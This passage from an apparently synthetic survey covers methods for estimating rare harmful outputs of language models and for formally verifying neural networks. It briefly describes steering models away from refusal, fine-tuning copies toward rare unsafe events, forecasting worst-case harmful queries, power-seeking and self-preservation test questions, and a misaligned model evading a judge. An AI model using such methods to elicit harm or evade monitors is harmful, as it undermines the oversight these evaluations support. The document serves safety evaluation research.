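| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling had the lowest average loss at every model size. Gradient sampling did relatively worse as the models grew, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models being less linear and depending more on interactions between tokens. Even the best results are modest. The best average losses in the table are about 1.40, the loss a method would have if every estimate were ten times too high.

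Importance sampling requires finding examples of the failure, so it is at least as hard as adversarial search. Wu and Hilton illustrate this limit with a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function's outputs as random. Activation extrapolation could in principle handle such cases because it doesn't require samples that contain failures, but its assumptions have so far limited its accuracy. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption is the main source of error.

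### Zero estimates and the cost of underestimation

If importance sampling finds no failure, its estimate is exactly zero, and the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula that they fitted to the true probabilities. An evaluator of a real system doesn't have the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore propose a loss that works on unadjusted estimates. For a single event it is

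∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. For example, if α is 2 and ε is a hundredth of the true probability, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 95. The exponent α sets how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. With ε = 0 and α = 2, the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. At α = 1.5 the two losses are equal. When averaging over many events, Parulekar and Liu rescale the losses so that the same relative error counts about equally whether the event is rare or very rare.

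Parulekar and Liu also adapted multilevel splitting to language models. Stefan Webb and colleagues had used it on image classifiers in 2019. Splitting relies on small random steps, but text can't change by small amounts, so Parulekar and Liu take the steps in the model's final activations instead. They first fit a heavy-tailed distribution to activations from ordinary inputs. The method then scores activations by the target token's lead over the highest-scoring other token, which is negative until the event occurs, and sets its levels automatically as it runs.

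On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the ranking of splitting and QLD depended on the loss. When overestimation and underestimation were penalised equally (α = 1.5), splitting was the best method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD beat splitting. This loss penalises underestimation more heavily, which favours QLD because its estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest events. The importance sampling methods, now without their adjustment, often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens.

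The evaluator therefore has to decide which error is worse before choosing a method. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure may accept many overestimates to avoid one underestimate, but someone with limited time to review hundreds of possible failures can't investigate so many false alarms.

These comparisons have two other sources of error. First, the reference probabilities are themselves estimates. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs yield only about four occurrences, which leaves a relative standard error of 48%. Second, splitting in activation space estimates a probability under the fitted distribution rather than the real one, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu describe the result as a diagnostic, not a certificate of safety.

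### Whole answers to a fixed query

Harmful answers can take countless forms, so a developer can't filter them out as easily as a single unwanted token. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives any harmful answer to a fixed query. The researchers first put 313 harmful requests to five chat models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When it sampled tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

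To avoid so much repeated sampling, they used importance sampling. The proposal was an unsafe version of the same model, made by steering its activations away from refusal. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. To keep these weights from varying too much, they could mix the proposal's word probabilities with the original model's, and could let the original model take over after the first few tokens. This took 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

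Long answers make the weights unstable, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 tokens multiplies to about 17,000, so one answer can dominate the estimate. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) address this while building the proposal. They train a copy of the model to make the event more likely, using a smooth stand-in for the event as the training signal. A penalty, whose strength depends on the effective sample size, keeps the copy close to the original. The method doesn't need examples of the event to start.

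Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events in two models, of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and had independent reference probabilities for all of them. In one family of events, chosen tokens appear in the output. For events in this family with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training was counted. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, averaged over events rarer than one in 10 million. These estimates are imprecise, but plain sampling would almost always have given zero. The events tested are far simpler than an agent deleting a database, for which a good stand-in may be hard to write.

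Splitting is also hard to apply when failure is judged on the whole answer. "The agent deleted important data" is either true or false, so it provides no score for a half-finished answer. The ideal score would be the probability that the answer, continued from this point, ends in failure. Yang and colleagues point out that before the first token this score is p, the number the evaluator is trying to find.

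An imperfect score can still be useful. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep a fixed number of partial answers, each with a weight. At regular points they sort them into groups, copy answers in the sparsely filled groups and drop some from the crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. Their estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that show the behaviour. It is correct on average whatever rule sorts the answers into groups, but a poor rule makes it vary widely from run to run.

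In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and the rare event was a toxic continuation, which had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. Sorting by the toxicity of the text so far gave an average estimate 50% too high over 40 runs, because the opening words seldom show whether a continuation will become toxic. Sorting by the model's activations at first and by toxicity later brought the average to within 1% to 4% of the reference value. The variation between runs was still larger than the estimate. The best version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and sorting by toxicity alone was less efficient than plain sampling.

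The method's advantage is clearest when people change the definition of failure after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after the runs had finished, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000, and then reused the old samples to estimate the new probability. The main versions of their method gave estimates within about 2% of the new value. Two rival methods, including that of Angell and colleagues, gave estimates about 60% too low because their proposals concentrated on answers that met the old definition.

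Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, take a finished text, regenerate everything after a random point, and tend to keep changes that move it towards the rare behaviour. They used this method to study how often a story-writing model produces text that is hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events, it never produced any with a probability below about one in 100,000.

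### Forecasting the worst query

An estimate for one query doesn't give the risk of a whole deployment, in which users send many different queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the highest elicitation probability among many queries from a much smaller sample. They also forecast the aggregate risk, the probability of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one answer:

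1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If 300,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the aggregate risk is 95%, although no single query looks dangerous.

For the worst query, let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. A sample of 1,000 queries shows roughly what Q(100) is, but not Q(100,000). Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

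ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which is about −1.5 for a probability of 1% and 2.3 for 90%. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values of a random quantity follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the share S(ψ) of queries with scores above ψ satisfies

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

for high scores, where a is negative. The evaluator fits this straight line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extends it. Setting S equal to 1/n and solving gives

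−ln Q(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a).

If p is the worst query's probability of eliciting the failure, −log p shrinks as a power of the number of queries, n. In a hypothetical case where a = −2, −log p is proportional to 1/√n. If the worst of 1,000 queries then had an elicitation probability of 1%, the worst of 100,000 would have a probability of about 63%.

| Number of queries | −ln Q(n) | Forecast for the worst query |
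|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.46 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 0.46 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 86% |

A query that fails once in a hundred attempts at the test's scale thus becomes one that fails more than half the time at a hundred times that scale. The forecast is sensitive to the fitted slope, which ten points don't determine very precisely. If the power were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the figure at 100,000 queries would be 48%, and with 0.6 it would be 75%.

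Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries for two Claude models and their base versions. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest.

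The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to believe that a release is safe. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If the average error and the share within a factor of ten were calculated from the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. With larger samples of 1,000 queries, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, depending on deployment size.

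These tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. They included only substances for which no query in the sample reached an elicitation probability of 50%. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query in the larger set would exceed 50% in three-quarters of cases.

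They also varied the system prompt and asked a model multiple-choice questions with a power-seeking or self-preserving option. For each question, they forecast the highest probability, across a large number of prompts, that the model would choose that option. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. Forecasts are most needed when no prompt in the sample has led the model to choose that option, and in those cases the errors were 14 points for their method and 18 for the baseline.

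### If the queries change

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that small changes in wording could violate this assumption. They had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, keeping the meaning and avoiding any attempt to trick the target model. Rewriting often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the rewrite most likely to elicit one.

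The 19% estimate is the highest of 25, so it may partly reflect chance, though plain sampling confirmed that the worst rewrites produce harmful answers more often. If one user in a thousand switched from the original wording to the rewrite with the 19% estimate, Phi-4's average failure rate on the request would rise about 200-fold.

A forecast can take such variation into account if the sample contains it. Angell and colleagues pooled the 7,725 rewrites and used 30% of them to predict the rest. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the probability that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

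1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The predictions were close to the actual results, but Jones and colleagues had split the pool at random, so both parts came from the same distribution. Real users change their habits, and attackers adapt to the model's answers. The researchers suggest updating the forecast during deployment with queries as they arrive. This would deal with gradual change better than with a sudden new attack.

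### If the tail isn't in the sample

The straight-line fit also assumes that the ten highest scores in the sample come from the same tail that produces the highest scores in a larger deployment. Suppose one query in 10,000 contains a trigger that raises the elicitation probability to 90%, while the scores of other queries are much lower and follow a Gumbel pattern. A sample of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing no trigger. The fit could then describe the ordinary queries perfectly but fail to account for the triggers, about ten of which would appear in a deployment of 100,000 queries.

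The mathematics doesn't guarantee the Gumbel pattern either. Jones and colleagues motivate it by analogy with the predictable improvement of language models as training grows, and by noting that the maxima of many distributions follow it. An evaluator can check the pattern within the available data by fitting the line to a few hundred queries and forecasting the worst of several thousand. A poor forecast is a reason to distrust the extrapolation, but even a good one supports it only up to the number of queries tested. Jones and colleagues' largest tests of the worst query stopped at 90,000 queries, far fewer than the billions that a popular service receives.

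### If the judge makes mistakes

Even a very good judge of whether an output is a failure can be too inaccurate for estimating how often rare failures occur. Suppose one answer in a million is harmful and the judge, usually another language model, wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. The estimate will be about 100 times too high, and nearly all the flagged answers will be harmless. The same judge would have a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers to the same query. Some of the requests that Angell and colleagues counted as eventually producing a harmful answer may therefore be false alarms.

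Importance sampling doesn't remove this error and can hide it. A proposal tuned to produce answers the judge flags may concentrate on harmless answers that the judge flags by mistake. To correct for this, the evaluator can have people read a sample of the flagged answers, chosen in proportion to their weights. If only three in ten are harmful, the evaluator should multiply the estimated rate by 0.3.

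Harmful answers that the judge misses are harder to correct for, because people would have to find them among a huge number of unflagged answers. Jones and colleagues' fixed sentence misses every answer that gives the same information in other words. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that evade the judge, and the estimate would then be too low however many answers the evaluator sampled.

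## Proving that a region contains no failure

Random tests and searches examine only the inputs they run, so unsafe inputs can remain between them. Formal verification is a proof that every input in a stated region has a stated property. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so a verifier (the program that builds the proof) reasons about whole sets of inputs at once. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual form of the task. For a network f, a region X and a set S of unacceptable outputs, the verifier has to show that

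for every x in X, f(x) is not in S.

In the small example, f(x) = 1 − 2 max(0, x − 3), S is the set of negative numbers.

### Local and global properties

Local robustness requires every x within ε of one chosen input x₀ to get the same class as x₀. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, write the obvious global version, in which both inputs range over the whole input space, as

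for every x and every y: if |x − y| ≤ ε, then class(f(x)) = class(f(y)).

No useful classifier has this property, because inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together. In the small example, 3.499 is safe and 3.501 is unsafe.

Athavale and colleagues therefore make an exception for inputs near a boundary, where confidence is usually low. Their symmetric property requires two nearby inputs to get the same class only if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold τ on both. A stricter, asymmetric property requires this if confidence exceeds τ on at least one of them.

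In the small example, let f(x) again be the score for "safe" and 0 the score for "unsafe". With τ = 70%, the network is confident in "safe" below 3.08 and in "unsafe" above 3.92. The symmetric property holds for any ε up to 0.84, but the asymmetric property holds only up to 0.42, the distance from either confident region to the boundary at 3.5.

Neither property requires the answers to be correct. A network that gives every input the same class satisfies both.

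### Interval bounds

The simplest proof method starts with lower and upper limits for each input and calculates limits for every later number in the network. In the small example, suppose x lies between −3 and 3. Then x − 3 lies between −6 and 0, so the ReLU unit outputs 0 and f(x) is exactly 1. This proves that the whole range is safe.

The range contains 99.73% of the inputs, so the proof also shows that the failure probability is at most 0.27%. About 1,100 random tests without a failure would give the same bound, but only with 95% confidence.

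For x between −4 and 4, x − 3 lies between −7 and 1, the ReLU output between 0 and 1, and f(x) between −1 and 1. The lower limit is negative, so the proof fails. Interval limits can be wider than the true range, so the failed proof alone doesn't show that the network is unsafe. But running the network at x = 4 gives −1, which is a counterexample.

Interval bounds can become too wide when the same quantity enters a calculation twice. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0. If x lies between 0 and 1, each term also lies between 0 and 1, but subtracting the intervals gives −1 to 1 because the calculation treats the terms as if one could be 0 while the other is 1.

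Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, shows how interval limits can cause a false alarm. A small network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two class scores. The limits put the first score between 0 and 10 and the second between −4 and 4, so the second class appears able to win. If the verifier instead keeps each score as a formula in the inputs, repeated terms cancel. The first score then lies between 2 and 8 and the second between −1 and 1, which proves that the first class always wins.

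### The linear relaxation of a ReLU unit

Formulas of this kind stay exact as long as every ReLU unit is either on or off throughout the region. If a unit's input z ranges from a negative number a to a positive number b, its graph bends inside the range and no single linear formula fits. The verifier then encloses the graph between straight lines. The output max(0, z) is at least 0, at least z, and at most

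b(z − a)/(b − a),

which is the line joining the two ends of the graph. Together the lines form a triangle that contains the bent graph. This is the linear relaxation of the unit.

When x lies between −4 and 4 in the small example, a is −7 and b is 1. The upper line gives max(0, x − 3) ≤ (x + 4)/8, so

f(x) ≥ 1 − 2(x + 4)/8 = −x/4.

Interval bounds gave only f(x) ≥ −1 for the whole range. The relaxation gives the same bound at x = 4 but also proves that f(x) ≥ 0 for all x between −4 and 0, so only the positive inputs still need checking.

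In a deep network, the verifier substitutes these linear limits backwards, layer by layer, until it has limits on the output in terms of the inputs. Each relaxed unit adds some slack, and later layers can magnify it.

### Splitting into cases

If the limits are too loose, the verifier can divide the problem and bound each part separately, for example by cutting the input region into pieces. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on 0 to 1, interval limits on n equal pieces give −1/n to 1/n, so 16 pieces are enough to prove that the result never falls below −0.1.

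The other way is to split on a unit. The verifier analyses the inputs for which the unit is on separately from those for which it is off, so neither case needs a relaxation of that unit. In the small example, the unit is off for x between −4 and 3, where f(x) = 1. It is on between 3 and 4, where f(x) = 7 − 2x, which has a minimum of −1 at x = 4. Once the verifier has split on every unit that can switch, each case is a single linear piece and the calculation is exact.

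The difficulty is the number of cases. A network with 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, more than 10⁹⁰. Good limits make most splits unnecessary, but the problem is NP-hard, and no known method is fast for every network. A verifier can therefore give three answers:

- Proved: the limits rule out a failure in every case.
- Counterexample: the verifier has found an input in the region that fails.
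- Undecided: the verifier has run out of time or memory, or doesn't split and its limits are too loose.

A verifier is sound if it reports "proved" only when the property holds, so its limits on the network's outputs may be too wide but never too narrow. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves or disproves the property. Verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete.

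### The aircraft networks

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system that Bak and Tran studied. Each of its 45 networks has 300 ReLU units in six layers. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties for them. One is that a network never advises "do nothing" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 queries. The first attempts to check them took from seconds to days per query, and some didn't finish.

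An annual competition now runs the same queries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. One of them, PyRAT, proved the first 45 in under three seconds each. A deliberately simple tool settled 92. It searches for counterexamples with PGD and then applies linear relaxations without splitting.

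The ten properties concern single advisories, not whole flights, so even 186 proofs would not have ruled out collisions like those Bak and Tran found.

### Proofs about pairs of inputs

A global robustness proof has to compare two runs of the network on different inputs. If a verifier bounds each run separately and subtracts, it ignores how the runs are related and can overestimate the difference between their outputs, just as it would if it bounded the two terms of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) separately. Athavale and colleagues illustrate this with two copies of a small network that receive the same input. Their outputs are always equal, but separate relaxations allow them to differ by up to 1 in either direction.

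Their tool, TwoSafe, therefore calculates limits on the difference between the two runs at every layer, as well as on each run. It represents each input as a shared part plus a small shift of its own. For inputs between 0 and 1 that may differ by up to 0.1, the shared part ranges from 0.05 to 0.95 and each shift is at most 0.05 in either direction. These ranges cover exactly the permitted pairs. If the limits are too loose, TwoSafe splits the range of the shared part or of one of the shifts.

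The next table shows some results for the symmetric property. For each ε, it gives the lowest threshold, of those tested between 60% and 99%, at which TwoSafe completed a proof.

| Network's task | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | Threshold | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who passes the bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 60% | 2 s |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 80% | 58 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 60% | 6,914 s |
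| Recognising activity from body sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 90% | 11 s |

This is a large advance over the earlier method, which had handled networks with up to 15 ReLU units. On the activity network with ε = 0.01, TwoSafe proved the property at thresholds of 90% and 99%, timed out at 70% and 80%, and found a counterexample at 60%. That network's training favoured small weights, which other work has found to make proofs easier. This may explain why its proof took seconds while the aircraft network's took almost two hours.

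The proofs also cover different regions. For the activity network, the proof covers every combination of sensor values between −1 and 1, including many that no human body could produce. The aircraft result is global in form, but it covers only narrow ranges of distance and speed rather than the system's whole operating range. The permitted differences are also small. An ε of 0.01 is half a per cent of the range from −1 to 1.

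### How large a network current tools can handle

The 2026 competition's main track had 3,373 queries on 24 sets of networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Second place went to Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Here are α,β-CROWN's results on five of the sets.

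| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

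The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved all 18 queries about VGG16, though in some of them only a single pixel could change. It left more than a third of the transformer queries undecided, even though the transformers were about 2,000 times smaller and no pixel value could change by more than 1/255. Attention multiplies activations together and uses softmax, and both operations are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU unit. The transformer set also excludes queries that a simple method could prove, so the share proved isn't a success rate for ordinary pictures.

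Engineers can make proofs easier by including interval bounds in the training loss, but this reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network trained this way that classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly. For 66.0%, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value altered the answer. With changes of up to 8/255, a similar network's accuracy was 57.2%, and the proof succeeded for 35.5%. By comparison, Paiton and colleagues' conventionally trained network classified 95% of unaltered pictures correctly.

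Verifiers can have bugs. The competition's organisers accept a tool's claim of proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and they don't yet require a proof that a separate program can check. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. The designers had removed queries with known counterexamples, so the set would be unlikely to expose a false proof.

Across the main track, the organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Rounding can also cause errors. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds each result, which can put an input very close to the boundary on the wrong side. Le and Cao cite a benchmark of such cases on which 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong.

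### Certificates and retraining

A proof applies to only one set of weights. Le and Cao found on MNIST that networks that differ only in their random seed can differ widely in how many proofs succeed. They repeated the experiment with photographs of Mars, training ten networks to recognise frost. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points between networks. The share of images with a proof averaged 39% at a radius of 0.0009, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

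A developer might respond by training several networks and keeping the one with the most proofs. To see whether its advantage would carry over to new images, Le and Cao split each set of 100 test images in half and compared the networks' results on the two halves. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97, so a network that did well on one half did well on the other. On the Mars images it was as low as 0.31, though ten networks are too few to measure a correlation precisely.

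The variation between seeds also affects comparisons between training methods. Le and Cao examined 11 papers that reported improvements in certified robustness, and the largest improvement in each was between 2 and 10 points. None of the papers gave a confidence interval. If seeds alone can produce differences of that size, one training run per method is too few to show which is better.

### Random smoothing

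Randomized smoothing is a statistical alternative for networks too large to verify directly, and it needs only the network's predictions. It replaces the classifier f with a new classifier, g. To classify x, g adds random normal noise to many copies of x, runs f on each, and returns the most common prediction. Even if f changes sharply near x, the share of copies that get a given prediction changes only gradually as x moves.

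In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved exactly how gradually. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every input value, and f gives the leading class with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then g gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p, such as 2.33 for p = 99%. In the example with σ = 1 and x = 0, the noisy input stays below 3.5 with probability Φ(3.5), so R is 3.5, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. The match is exact because the formula assumes the worst arrangement of unsafe inputs consistent with p, and the example has that arrangement: a flat boundary with everything beyond it unsafe.

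In practice p is unknown, so the evaluator estimates a lower limit by sampling. Suppose the evaluator identifies the leading class from a small first sample, and the network then assigns that class to all 10,000 further noisy copies. By the 3/n bound, p is at least 99.97% with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 1.7. If only 99% of the copies got that class, the radius would be a little under 1.2.

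The calculation doesn't depend on the network's size or internal structure. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet photographs and certified correct answers for 49% of them within a radius of 0.5, at a time when direct verification couldn't handle networks of that size.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, so the developer has to deploy g and run the network many times for each input. Each certificate is based on a random sample, so it has a small, known chance of being wrong. More noise allows a larger radius but makes pictures harder to recognise. A certificate covers only the area around one input, measured by Euclidean distance.

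### Error bounds that grow with distance from the data

Certificates around test inputs do not cover inputs far from all of them. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) gives an upper bound on a network's error at such inputs. The error is the difference between the network's output and the true quantity it is meant to predict, which developers know only from noisy training examples.

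Their method requires a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast a function can change. If neither the network nor the true function changes by more than L per unit of distance, the simplest version of the bound is

error at x ≤ 2L · (distance from x to the nearest training input) + noise.

If the network reproduces the training value, it differs from the true function at that input only by noise. Each can then change by up to L per unit of distance from the input, and they may change in opposite directions, which gives the factor of 2. Suppose L is 2, there is no noise, and a network predicts a margin of 1 for a controlled vehicle. The true margin is then certain to be positive only within 0.25 of a training input. Further away, the bound does not rule out a failure.

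Ataei and colleagues derive tighter bounds for networks that end in splines, smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. In a simulation, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting other agents whose behaviour it had to learn. Using the bounds in its safety filter reduced the average collision rate from 1.8% to 1.1%.

The weak point is L, because the developer can limit how fast the network changes by restricting its weights but can only assume a limit for the true function. If the assumed L is too small, the true error can exceed the bound. If L is very large, the bound is valid but too wide to be useful except close to the data.

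### Requests in ordinary language

A proof requires a precisely defined region. For a photograph, the region can be all images whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most 2/255, although this covers only a tiny part of what a camera might see. For a chat model, the region of interest might be all requests for help with making a weapon, in any wording. No formula describes that set, and people disagree about whether some requests belong in it.

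The set of all texts up to a certain length is easy to define but far too large to check one text at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every text in the set. It argues that a proof is feasible only if the set has a compact formal description, such as a pattern or logical rule, that lets the verifier treat many texts together.

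The sentence classifiers in the competition rely on a workaround. Their designers took sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and generated variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing. An existing language model turned each variant into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point. The region is the smallest box containing the points for all the variants of one sentence, and the task is to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the right class.

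α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. But each counterexample is a point, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, either.

Researchers have begun to verify parts of larger language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of attention in the first two layers of GPT-2 (124 million parameters). The certificates cover small neighbourhoods of the activations that particular texts produce, but not the text that the model writes. One proposal from the work on sentence classifiers is to use small verified networks as filters that screen requests before they reach a larger model. Developers could then prove how the filter treats certain boxes of inputs, but would still have to test the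 larger model's answers.
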